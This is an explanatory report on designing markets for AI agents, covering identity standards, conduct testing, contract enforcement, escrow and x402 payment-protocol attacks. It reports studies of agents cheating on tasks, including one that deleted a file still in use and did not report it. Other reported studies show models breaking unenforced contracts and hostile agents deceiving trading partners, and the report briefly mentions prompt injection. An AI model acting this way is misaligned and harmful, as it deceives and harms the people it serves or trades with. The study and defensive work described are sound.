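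Agent Pay's data on a purchase can include the buyer's transaction limit. That does little harm in a shop with fixed prices, but a translation agent that learns the limit is $400 has no reason to offer to work for $350. AP2 handles this better because the spending limit is in the payment mandate, and the seller has to sign the price before it receives any mandate. A seller that processes its own payments could still learn the limit and remember it for next time.

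A common standard is still some way off. The FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, set up a working group on agent authentication in April 2026 and began work on payment specifications that draw on AP2 and Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). In September, its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) describing verifiable agents, clear limits and revocable authority as work still to be done.

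NIST is at an earlier stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 responses and that a demonstration project is planned. In November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as seeking comments, with a draft project description yet to come. A market that opens now will probably have to replace its credential format later.

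### Open or verified entry

A market could let in any agent with a key pair, which costs almost nothing to create. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such open environments from federated ones, whose members accept common rules. In an open environment, no central authority can expel anyone, and an agent that cheats can return under a new key, which is called whitewashing.

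Verified entry makes cheats easier to find and exclude, but it also keeps out some honest people. A freelance developer may have no registered company, and the issuer may not recognize a foreign translator's documents. Some buyers also have good reasons for privacy. If a retailer has to identify itself to order Polish product pages, it reveals where it plans to expand.

A list of approved agents also gives power to whoever controls it. Visa decides which agents are on its list, and a rejected developer could lose access to every merchant that relies on it. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer such as a bank vouches for the user, who can then authorize many different agents. In the other, each seller decides which agent companies it trusts. The second is simpler to set up, but it favors large agent companies, since a small one would have to persuade each seller separately.

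Competitors of those small companies are helping to write the standards. Members from Google, OpenAI and CVS Health chair FIDO's authentication group, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group, according to the FIDO Alliance. These firms have the expertise and will have to make the standards work, but they could favor requirements they already meet. An operator should therefore accept credentials from several issuers, tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and let them appeal.

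Selective disclosure reduces the loss of privacy by letting an agent reveal one fact in a credential without revealing the rest. The issuer combines each fact with a random number and computes a hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the fact. It then signs the list of hashes. To reveal a fact, the agent sends both the fact and its random number, and the other side recomputes the hash and checks that it is on the signed list. Without the random numbers, a seller could discover a hidden spending limit by hashing every likely amount and looking for a match.

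The retailer's agent could therefore show a translator that the translator is on the approved list without revealing who else is. But if the agent uses the same key everywhere, sellers who share their records can still link its purchases. Using a new key for each job would prevent that but make it harder to keep a record of the agent's conduct. Selective disclosure also doesn't help the freelancer who cannot get a credential.

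A sensible compromise is to make the checks depend on the amount at risk. An unverified agent might sell jobs of up to $20, for example, while a $400 job would require a known principal. The operator would have to apply the limit to groups of linked accounts, or one cheat could open twenty accounts and sell $400 worth of $20 jobs.

### Whether to test conduct before entry

An honest, fully verified firm can still deploy an agent that cheats. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a submission to NIST, proposes requiring agents to have a certificate of safe behavior before they act in sensitive settings.

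The best recent evidence on how much agents differ is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one test, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

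An operator should not ignore a gap that large. It also cannot rely on the developer's name, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. A certificate must cover an exact model version, and preferably the whole agent, because new instructions or tools can change how the same model behaves.

It is less clear how well these scores would predict behavior in a market, where the incentives to cheat are different. There is some reason to expect a connection, since *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Anthropic research from August found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. Even the best score, 0.8%, would mean 800 bad jobs a day in a market with 100,000 daily jobs, if the rate carried over.

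Agents can also pass short tests by luck. An agent that cheats in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not cheating in 20 independent runs. If its owner can take the 20-run test three times, the chance of passing at least once is about 74%. With 100 runs, the chance of passing on a single try falls to 0.6%. Operators should use long tests and count failed attempts. They should also keep the questions private, as Gray Swan does, so that developers cannot train on them.

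The examiner can miss things too. The UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

A strict pass mark would also shut out some small firms. InternetUA reports that the worst performers included open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which firms can download and run themselves. The operator could instead let an agent with a poor or missing score take small jobs with no access to private data, and require good results for larger jobs.

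### What a valid signature cannot show

Suppose both agents have passed every check, but the retailer wanted French for customers in Quebec and its agent understood French for France. Under AP2, the agent drafts the mandate and the user approves it on a screen that no language model controls. A hurried employee may see "French, 50 pages, $400" and approve. The signature proves that the retailer consented to those words, even though they leave the agent's misunderstanding uncorrected.

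More detail would help, but no mandate can cover everything. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to writing a complete contract, because a buyer cannot specify in advance what it would prefer in every possible case. AP2's standard conditions work best for goods with product codes. A program can check that a shoe is the right model, but it can't judge whether a translation is "accurate and natural French".

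Signatures do not reveal manipulation either. If a prompt injection persuades the retailer's agent to choose a worthless translator, the agent still signs the order with its genuine key. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the mandate to limit the damage. The mandate would block a manipulated price of $4,000 but allow a $400 order that returns 50 pages of nonsense.

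## Choose how promises between agents are enforced

A mandate limits how much the retailer can lose, but it doesn't make anyone do the work. Once the two agents agree on 50 pages for $400, the translation firm could save money by sending nothing, and the retailer by not paying.

A market can make it impossible to break a deal, for example by having a neutral program exchange the goods and the payment at the same moment. It can also let the parties set a penalty in advance, so that whoever breaks the deal owes the other, say, $200. Or it can leave agents free to cheat and punish those who do with fines, suspension or a bad record.

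### Whether agents keep promises that nobody enforces

Current models often break promises that nothing enforces. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unenforced 11-week catering contracts. To separate whether models keep their promises from how well they negotiate, it gave them 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that kept to the contract as long as the model did. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst as the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Breaches were just as common when the contracts were easier to fulfill.

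The researchers had told the models only to maximize their own payoff. When the prompt also forbade breaking the contract first or described incentives such as future dealings with the same partner, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, but the models earned less. A translation firm therefore has a reason to leave such a line out of its agent's prompt, and the retailer cannot check whether it is there.

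### Why a contract cannot cover the whole job

Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what should happen in some situations that matter. The translation contract is incomplete, as is the retailer's mandate, because neither can spell out everything that makes a translation good. A slogan that rhymes in English may have to be replaced with a new one in French, and a size chart may need new numbers.

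Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, list several reasons economists have given for such gaps. Both sides may know a fact but be unable to prove it to an outsider. An event may be too unlikely to justify a clause, and enforcing the clause may cost more than it saves. Some parties also keep terms vague to give themselves flexibility.

When Sajja and colleagues let models write their own contracts, none of the 159 contracts included a fallback clause, such as a lower payment after a short delivery, even though agents can draft clauses at almost no cost. Models added such clauses when prompted, but this did little to make the contracts more complete.

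### Eight versions of one market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares ways of enforcing deals in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3, bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one good. It lost 1 point for each unit it produced and earned 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. An agent that produced two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore gained 4 points, while an agent that never traded gained nothing.

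An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and send nothing back. Every agent was prompted to care only about its own total. Four hostile agents that always cheated joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, which brought them to 16 of 34.

The scores are average points per honest agent.

| Condition | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
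|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out a trade that both sides hand over to it | 359 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores, drop partners and ask for new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator warns, fines and then suspends agents for cheating or low activity | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can talk, but nothing enforces a deal | 318 | 1,209 |
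| Contracting | Both sides sign, and whoever breaks the deal pays the other 6 points | 271 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score for every agent | 283 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | A victim pays 1 point to complain; a guilty agent loses 5 and the victim gets 3 | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Any agent can spend 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Before trading began, the agents proposed rules for the mediator and voted on them. During the game, each side of a trade decided separately whether to hand the trade to the mediator. If both did, neither could cheat. Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of mediation itself deterred cheating.

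Mediation produced the most wealth but did not spread it the most evenly. Honest agents' scores were much closer together under governance.

### Why four safeguards did worse than none

Contracts slowed trade because the parties had to propose, review and sign each one before carrying it out. Agents rejected 723 of 4,817 contracts and let another 725 expire. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due, or 21.3%. Agents completed 2,717 trades in the market with contracts, compared with 12,563 in the market with communication only. Contracts also delayed honest agents, who would have delivered anyway and so gained little from them. The penalty was a flat 6 points, the value of two units, so an agent could still gain by cheating on a large order.

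Under the judicial rules, a victim had to pay a fee to complain and risked a further fine if the complaint failed. Ng and Shen report that few cheats faced a complaint. Sanctions suffered from free-riding. The agent that punishes a cheat bears the whole burden while every other agent shares the benefit, so each waits for another to act. The reputation score probably added little, because all agents already remembered how each partner had treated them.

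These explanations are incomplete. If agents rarely complained or punished, those two markets should have done about as well as the one with communication only, but they scored 30% and 43% lower. Hostile agents didn't cause the gap either, because both markets were already far behind in the first 50 rounds. Perhaps honest agents punished one another, or the extra options in the prompt distracted them. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that an optional safeguard is harmless if agents don't use it.

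### Attacks on the mediated market

Ng and Shen next tried to break the mediated market. They replaced the simple cheats with hostile agents running on DeepSeek-V3, and they revised the attackers' instructions over six versions. General lies did little damage because honest agents checked them against a public record of trades.

In the most effective attack, a hostile agent mentioned a real trade between two honest partners and then claimed that one of them was saving its best prices for someone else. The victim could verify the trade but not the claim about prices. The attackers sent 1,099 such messages, along with 766 offers meant to waste honest agents' goods and attention. In rounds 51 to 100, trade among honest agents was 28.5% lower than with the simple cheats. Over the whole run, the honest agents' score fell by 13.3%, to 1,350.

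That is still above the 1,209 points that honest agents earned with communication only, but those agents faced only the simple cheats. Ng and Shen ran the new attacks only on the mediated market, so nobody knows how much mediation helped against them. A mediator can guarantee that a trade goes through once two agents agree to it, but it can't make them trust each other enough to agree.

### How far to trust the ranking

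Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, and one result suggests that scores vary a lot by chance. The first version of the attack *raised* honest agents' score by 14%, to 1,773. Ng and Shen think the attackers accidentally made trading easier, but the attackers still cheated on every deal, so random variation between runs seems at least as likely. If chance can move a score by 14%, mediation's 15% lead over network rewiring is weak evidence that mediation works better. Its 29% lead over communication only is stronger evidence, but that result also needs repeating.

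All the agents also ran on the same model. Their prompt described delegation as "your strongest tool against defection" and included a sensible mediator design as an example. Agents without such advice might use a mediator less or design a worse one.

Mediation was also free. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that comparisons like this one mostly leave out the cost of the safeguards. The mediated market beat communication by only about 6,200 points in total across the 18 honest agents, and the mediator handled roughly 4,800 trades. By a rough calculation, a fee of 1.3 points per mediated trade would have erased that lead, assuming agents behaved the same. That fee is about a third of the 4 points of value created by the simplest swap, one unit for one unit.

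The biggest difference from the translation job is that the simulation's software could check everything that mattered. Units of good A are interchangeable, so the software only had to check whether they arrived. In the translation job, a mediator could guarantee that the retailer receives 50 files in exchange for $400, but the files might contain nonsense.

### Why another study found that contracts work

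Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged contracts much more favorably in *CoopEval*. Six models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games in which everyone does well if all cooperate but each player is tempted to cheat. On a scale from 0 (everyone cheats) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.072 without any safeguard. Two kinds of reputation record raised this to 0.227 and 0.321, repeated play with the same partner to 0.587, mediation to 0.695 and contracting to 0.801.

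One of the games, the prisoner's dilemma, shows how a contract can change incentives. Two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both sign a contract under which a lone cheat must give the other player 2 points. The cheat then ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and the other player with 2 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

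Contracting's lead over mediation came largely from two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, that often failed to use the mediator. In a simulated population where better-scoring models spread, contracting and mediation both came within 0.001 of full cooperation.

The two studies reach different conclusions about contracts mainly because they used different baselines. In CoopEval's baseline, players met once and knew nothing about each other, so a contract could increase cooperation a great deal. Ng and Shen's agents dealt with the same few neighbors for 200 rounds and remembered every betrayal. CoopEval's own score for repeated play suggests that these conditions alone produce a lot of cooperation. A contract can then add less, while its delays do just as much harm.

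The contracts also worked differently. CoopEval's players voted on one contract for the whole game and usually accepted the winner, whose payments were then applied automatically. They gave up nothing to negotiate. Ng and Shen's agents needed a new contract for each deal, and the paperwork took time away from trading. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde cautions that CoopEval compared particular versions of each safeguard and that other versions could change the ranking.

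The wording of a contract can matter as much as whether there is one. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of colored squares, paying for each step with chips. On some boards, each agent needed chips that only the other had. Both agents finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with one that software carried out automatically. Both finished only 46% of the time when the contract was in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each step.

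Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few. But agents with the ordinary-language version arranged fewer of the extra trades they still needed, and when they refused one, they nearly always cited the contract. These were older models, and most played each board only once. Still, the retailer's agent could make the same mistake by assuming that "50 pages" included the image captions and not ordering them separately.

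### A loss that rules cannot remove

Better wording has limits, and Huang and colleagues try to prove where they lie. They compare the best total outcome for everyone with the best that self-interested agents would stably reach under a given set of rules, M. "Stably" means that no agent could gain by changing only its own behavior. The average difference is the cooperation gap:

Δ(M) = E[W\*(ω) − W_M(ω)]

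Here ω is the situation that arises, W\*(ω) is the greatest total benefit possible in it, and W_M(ω) is the greatest total benefit that is stable under the rules M. The theorem is that Δ(M) is positive for every available set of rules if each one leaves some chance of a situation where the best outcome isn't stable.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from that condition, so what matters is when the condition holds. It holds, for example, when rules can respond only to what someone can prove. Suppose careful translation costs the translation firm $200, with $60 for computing and $140 for checking, while careless translation costs $60. Both produce the same record of 50 French pages delivered on time. If the contract pays P for that record, careful work earns P − $200 and careless work earns P − $60. Careless work earns $140 more whatever P is, and no bonus or fine based on that record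 can change this.

Agents can profit from breaking promises when penalties are too small. For example, a market that can take at most $150 from an agent cannot deter a breach that would earn the agent $2,000.

The theorem doesn't apply when contracts are complete or when the market can impose unlimited penalties for the right things. Even where it applies, the loss can change. If an evaluator can tell careful work from careless work, the record reflects the difference and the contract can reward care.

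Huang and colleagues tested the idea with five models in a prisoner's dilemma where players also chose how much effort to put in. Contracts could cover cooperation but not effort. When software enforced the contracts, models told to be selfish cooperated in 82% of games but reached the best joint outcome in only about 40%, because they skimped on effort.

### Whether to rely on agents that care about others

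Huang and colleagues conclude that agents should be prosocial, meaning they give some weight to everyone's welfare. Such an agent maximizes its own payoff plus λ times everyone's combined payoff, where λ is zero for a purely selfish agent. Suppose careless translation saves the firm $140 but costs the retailer $800 in lost sales. The combined payoff falls by $660, so an agent with λ above about 0.21 would do the careful work without enforcement.

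In the effort experiment, prosocial models, which were told to maximize the group's total, reached the best joint outcome in more than 99% of games, with or without a contract. This mainly shows that models follow instructions. Four of the five models showed almost no concern for others unless prompted. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that more capable models sometimes cooperate less, even when they lose nothing by helping.

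Some evidence suggests that good conduct can spread. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one cooperative agent in a repeated team version of the prisoner's dilemma could make others more cooperative just by talking to them.

It is hard to rely on prosocial agents in markets, however. The retailer pays for an agent that looks after the retailer's interests, and would not want one that gives up $100 because the translation firm could use it. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, and that a single cheat can cause cooperation to collapse. They suggest letting agents inspect one another's code before they deal, but a firm could show one program and run another. An operator can reasonably favor agents that test well for honesty, but it should still enforce their promises.

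### Which deals suit which enforcement

The choice depends mostly on what a program can check, and one job may need several kinds of enforcement.

| Promise | What a program can check | Enforcement that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a data file for a payment | Whether the file is the exact one the buyer ordered | A mediator that exchanges both at once |
| Supply $60 of computing | How many minutes the machine has run | Payment in small steps, so that neither side can take much |
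| Deliver 50 French pages by Friday noon | Page count, language and time | A standard penalty that rises with the price and the delay |
| Translate them well | Very little | Payment only after an evaluator approves the work |
| Treat customers honestly over many jobs | Patterns in the operator's records | Fines and suspension by the operator |

When a program can check everything, the best choice is to make breach impossible, because nobody has to catch or pursue a cheat. The operator should make this the default and keep the fee well below the gains from a typical trade. Penalties suit promises that an honest firm may sometimes have to break. If the translation firm's computing fails on Thursday, a late delivery with a discount is better for both sides than a canceled job. The operator should supply standard terms so agents don't have to negotiate a contract for every $400 deal.

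Punishing agents afterward works best for conduct that shows up only across many deals. The operator should investigate and pay for it, since the agents bore that cost in Ng and Shen's two worst markets. Customers should also be free to stop dealing with a bad supplier, which may be why network rewiring did well.

Translation quality remains the hardest part to enforce. If the firm saves $140 by being careless and loses the $400 payment when an evaluator catches it, careful work is more profitable only if the evaluator catches more than 35% of careless jobs.

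## Hold the money until the work is delivered

The threat of losing $400 deters the translation firm only until it is paid. The retailer bears the risk if it pays in advance, and the firm bears it if payment comes after delivery. Escrow protects both but makes them depend on whoever holds the money.

### Cards, final payments and escrow

People who shop online rarely need escrow because card payments already give buyers similar protection. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the card's issuer first checks the purchase and reserves the money, and the merchant collects it later. If the goods never come, the buyer can ask the issuer for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Chargebacks work because the seller's bank can take the money back from the seller. If the seller has emptied its account and disappeared, that bank usually bears the loss,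 so banks check merchants before accepting them.

Cards are expensive for small purchases, though. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, puts the fixed part of the fee at 30 cents, which would add 30% to the cost of a $1 purchase. An x402 payment costs far less, but once it settles, the buyer cannot reverse it or ask for a chargeback.

| Arrangement | Retailer's risk | Translation firm's risk |
|---|---|---|
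| Final payment in advance | Loses $400 if the work is bad or never comes | Almost none |
| Final payment after delivery | Almost none, since it can refuse to pay | Spends $200 on careful work and may earn nothing |
| Card payment with chargebacks | Small, if it complains in time | May lose the $400 weeks later, even to a false complaint |
| Escrow | The holder may release the money for bad work | The holder may refund the money for good work |

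### An x402 payment, step by step

Suppose the translation agent rents its $60 of computing in 60 blocks of $1 each. Under *x402 Specification v2*, it could buy one block like this:

1. The translation agent asks the computing agent's server for machine time.

2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and lists the price, the recipient's address and a time limit.

3. The translation agent signs an authorization to transfer $1 to that address. The authorization has an expiry time and a random number, called a nonce, which the payment system will accept only once. The agent then repeats its request with the authorization attached.

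4. The server forwards the authorization to a facilitator. The facilitator checks the signature, the amount, the expiry time and the buyer's balance, and simulates the transfer. No money moves yet.

5. The server does the work.

6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

7. The server sends the result with a receipt.

Some servers deliver the result right after the fourth step, before the money has moved, while others wait for settlement. In both cases, nobody holds the dollar while the server is working, because a facilitator only checks and forwards payments (Cloudflare). The buyer could spend it elsewhere during that time.

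Settlement isn't quite instant either. A blockchain occasionally discards its newest blocks, so a payment gets safer as more blocks follow it. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, recommend that sellers on the blockchain Base wait at least 3 blocks (about 6 seconds) for purchases under $1 and at least 12 blocks (about 24 seconds) for those above $10.

### Service without payment, and payment without service

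Payment and delivery are separate events, so one can happen without the other. Li and colleagues simultaneously sent 1,000 copies of a single payment to a live test service. In the worst round, the service delivered 248 times and received one payment. The nonce prevented the money from moving more than once, but the server kept no record that it had already delivered.

In other cases, the buyer paid and received nothing. Anyone who sees a payment authorization on its way to the server can submit it to the blockchain first. The buyer's money then goes to the seller, but the server's attempt to settle fails, so the server does not deliver.

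These weaknesses are common. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions, and every one broke at least one of eight basic safety rules. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used mathematical models of x402, AP2 and two other protocols to find 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. Typically each step was valid on its own, but the whole transaction didn't match what the user had authorized. Some of these inconsistencies may not be exploitable, but evidence from outside the models, including working attacks, supports ten of them.

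*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties a sound payment system must satisfy and measures what happens when x402 services violate them.

| Property | What it requires | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment integrity | Every delivery has a confirmed payment from the buyer to that seller | A service that could settle 10 payments a second answered a burst of 50 requests and collected 5 payments |
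| Value consistency | The payment covers the price | 50 simultaneous requests relied on one spending allowance, and only 4 payments went through |
| Context binding | An authorization pays only for the item requested | A payment for one item unlocked another at the same price in 100 of 100 trials |
| Single use of an authorization | One authorization buys one delivery | One payment bought two deliveries in 3 of 50 rounds |
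| Conservation of execution | Costly work starts only once the payment is confirmed or locked | Buyers who disconnected partway through an answer avoided paying in every trial |

The seven steps above break the last rule, because the server does the work before it settles the payment. For cheap work, the seller can reasonably accept this and withhold the result until the payment settles. A buyer who cheats can then waste the seller's computing but gains nothing. For expensive work, the seller should have the buyer lock up the maximum price first, then take the actual cost and refund the rest.

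Holding the money until delivery doesn't determine what the price should be. An AI model may do a lot of hidden reasoning before it writes a short answer, and a buyer can phrase a request so that it does more. Suppose a seller sets a price based only on the visible answer, while the cost of producing that answer ranges from $1 to $16. The best compromise is $4, which is four times the lowest cost and a quarter of the highest. Any other price would make one of those ratios more extreme. To do better, the seller has to limit the hidden reasoning or charge for it.

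### What developers have fixed

In February 2026, Coinbase, which launched x402, fixed two bugs that produced invalid signatures when an agent signed several payments at once. In March, x402's developers added a two-minute memory of recent payments on the blockchain Solana, which partly prevents double deliveries there. The companies whose facilitators Wang and colleagues tested also adopted mitigations.

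Context binding is harder to fix because the buyer's signature has to change. Ling, Chen and colleagues propose adding a hash of the full request to what the buyer signs. In version 2 of the specification, the buyer still signs only the payer, recipient, amount, times and nonce. Jiang and colleagues designed a repair for each violation they found and verified it in their models, but several of the issues were still being investigated or mitigated when they published in September.

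Operators can act before the protocol changes by requiring sellers to settle payment before they deliver and to keep a record of every authorization they have accepted. Ling, Chen and colleagues built a set of defenses that stopped all 500 attacks they tried and added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request, though it does not address context binding. They also designed the attacks, so other attackers might do better.

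### The $400 job in escrow

None of this protects the retailer from a bad translation. For that, a market can put the money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and releases them by fixed rules. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard way to do this on Ethereum and similar blockchains. The standard is still a draft. Under it, the translation job would go as follows:

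1. The retailer's agent creates a job that names the translation firm, an evaluator and an expiry time.

2. Once the two sides agree on the price, the retailer's agent pays $400 into the contract. It can't take the money back on its own.

3. The translation agent submits its work by recording a reference to the files, such as a hash.

4. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the firm, minus any fees. If the evaluator rejects it, the contract refunds the retailer.

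5. If the job expires before the evaluator decides, anyone can trigger a full refund to the retailer.

The contract has only one deadline, which covers both the work and the evaluation. Suppose the pages are due on Friday at noon and the job expires at 6 p.m. The firm could submit them at 5:55 and leave the evaluator five minutes to read 50 pages. An operator can prevent this with an optional add-on, called a hook, that blocks submissions after noon.

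A buyer that doesn't respond is a bigger problem. The standard lets the retailer name itself as the evaluator, which is cheap and fast. Suppose the firm submits good pages at noon and the retailer's agent does nothing. At 6 p.m. the retailer can reclaim its $400 and keep the pages, while the firm has spent $200 and earned nothing.

Paying the seller by default would fix this, but a dishonest seller could then submit nonsense and hope the buyer's agent has crashed. For small jobs, a sensible compromise is to give the buyer a few hours to object and pay the seller automatically if there is no objection. An independent evaluator would decide any objection. ERC-8183 allows the evaluator to be a smart contract, so an operator could program this rule without changing the standard.

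Each subcontract should expire well before the job that depends on it. The translation firm can't spend the $400 while it is in escrow, so it has to find $60 elsewhere to rent computing. Suppose it puts the $60 in escrow for the computing job, and the computing agent's machine fails on Thursday afternoon. If the computing job expires on Thursday at 6 p.m., the firm gets its money back and has until noon on Friday, when the translation is due, to use another machine. If it expires on Friday at 6 p.m., the $60 may stay locked until after that deadline.

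ERC-8183 doesn't link the two jobs, though a participant in its forum discussion has suggested supporting linked jobs. For now, if the computing works but the evaluator rejects the translation, the firm still has to pay the $60 for computing. If the firm paid the whole $60 in advance through x402 and the machine failed, it would lose the money. Buying computing in $1 blocks limits that loss to about $1.

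### How much power the evaluator has

Under ERC-8183, a dishonest evaluator can approve nonsense or reject perfect work, and the standard includes no way to appeal. With escrow, the retailer and the firm no longer need to trust each other, but both have to trust the evaluator.

An operator should also pay the evaluator the same fee whether it approves or rejects the work. In the sample code published with the standard, the evaluator earns its fee only when it approves. With a 2% fee, it would get $8 for approving the translation and nothing for rejecting it.

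Using several evaluators still requires a judgment about how many must agree. In the forum thread on *ERC-8183*, a developer described an evaluator made of three AI models. Two confirmed a piece of work and the third found the evidence insufficient. The threshold was higher than two out of three, so the evaluator rejected the work. With a lower threshold, the seller would have been paid on the same evidence.

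Buyers can safely have the power to release the money early, but not the power to reject work. A buyer who releases the money early risks only its own money, and most jobs would then need no evaluator.

### How large a deposit should be

Escrow can return the retailer's $400, but an agent that only has to return the money if caught loses nothing by cheating. A market can therefore require a stake, a deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats.

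Suppose the translation firm can gain $400 by submitting worthless pages that cost it nothing to produce, and the evaluator catches this with probability 0.25. When the evaluator catches it, the retailer gets the $400 back and the firm loses its deposit D. Cheating gains the firm 0.75 × $400 = $300 on average and costs it 0.25 × D, so the deposit must exceed $1,200 for cheating to lose money on average. In general, if cheating gains G and the evaluator catches it with probability p, the deposit must exceed G × (1 − p)/p.

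| Chance of catching the cheat | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $400 |
| 25% | $1,200 |
| 10% | $3,600 |
| 5% | $7,600 |

If the firm could keep the $400 even when the evaluator caught it, the deposit would have to exceed $1,600 at a 25% chance of being caught. The deposit also has to grow with the number of open jobs. If one deposit of $1,200 covers ten translations, the firm can cheat on all ten at once and gain up to $4,000.

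Large deposits hurt honest firms when evaluators make mistakes. Careful work costs the translation firm $200 and normally earns it a $200 profit. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of good work, the firm loses its costs and its deposit each time, a total of $1,400. Its average profit falls to $40 a job, and at an error rate of 12.5% it falls to zero. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes the same trade-off in a more general model, where larger stakes deter cheating but can make honest work more expensive. A better evaluator catches more cheats, so a smaller deposit is enough to deter them, and honest firms lose less when their work is wrongly rejected.

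Evaluators may need deposits as well. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* argued that an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption. The participant also proposed assigning evaluators at random, with better odds for those with larger deposits, so that a client cannot choose a friendly one. That works only if no single party controls a large share of the deposits.

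### Whether smart contracts can replace courts

Xu argues that a smart contract can serve as "the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system" for agents, which nobody can sue. For example, one agent hires another to run a computation and pays when it receives a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. This works because a program can check the proof by itself, but there is no cryptographic proof that a slogan sounds natural in French. A smart contract has to rely on someone to report facts from outside the blockchain, and for the translation, the evaluator does this.

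Smart contracts also have bugs. The text of ERC-8183 requires the buyer to state the expected price when it pays, so that the seller can't change the price at the last moment, but the sample code leaves this check out. With that code, a dishonest firm could raise the price from $400 to $4,000 just before the retailer's agent pays, and the contract would take the full amount if the agent had given it access to that much money.

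The sample code also lets an administrator replace the program, or raise the fees to 100% of the price after the buyer has paid into escrow. Operators may well copy this code, so members of a market should find out who can change its escrow contract and how much notice of a change they would get.

Even a perfect program can't undo a payment it has already made. If the retailer finds a serious error a week after the evaluator approved the work, the escrow will already be empty. An operator could pay $340 on approval and hold the other $60 for two weeks, but some errors will take longer to appear.

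A court can't reverse the transfer at that point, but it can still order the translation firm to repay the money. The dispute in *Quoine* reached court even though filled orders were irreversible under the exchange's terms. A lawsuit costs too much for a single $400 job, so the escrow's decision is final in practice. A lawsuit becomes worth the cost if a firm cheats thousands of customers or leaks unpublished text. Smart contracts can replace an escrow agent and reduce how often people need a court.

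### When a market needs a clearing house

Escrow works well when the buyer pays for a job in full at the start, but less well for promises about the future. Suppose the translation firm agrees to buy 1,000 hours of computing next month at $2 an hour. If the price rises to $3 by then and the seller disappears, escrow would return the firm's $2,000, but replacing the computing would cost $3,000.

A clearing house covers this kind of loss by becoming the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. If the original seller disappears, the clearing house still has to provide the computing at $2. It protects itself by collecting margin, money that members deposit against possible losses. As the price moves, it regularly collects the losing side's losses and pays them to the other side. It also keeps extra margin in case the price moves further before it can replace a member that fails.

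Sometimes a failed seller's margin doesn't cover the cost of replacing it. If that cost is $500, the clearing house might take $300 from the seller's margin, $50 from the seller's contribution to a shared fund and $50 from its own capital. The remaining $100 would come from the other members' contributions to the fund.

A clearing house can also net payments against each other. Suppose the translation agent owes the computing agent $60, the computing agent owes a data agent $50, and the data agent owes the translation agent $45. Paying each debt separately would require $155 in payments. With netting, the translation agent pays $15, the computing agent receives $10 and the data agent receives $5.

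Most agent markets today don't need a clearing house, because small purchases that settle at once leave nothing to guarantee. One becomes useful when agents trade promises of future delivery, or when they owe each other so much that locking up the full price of every deal is too expensive.

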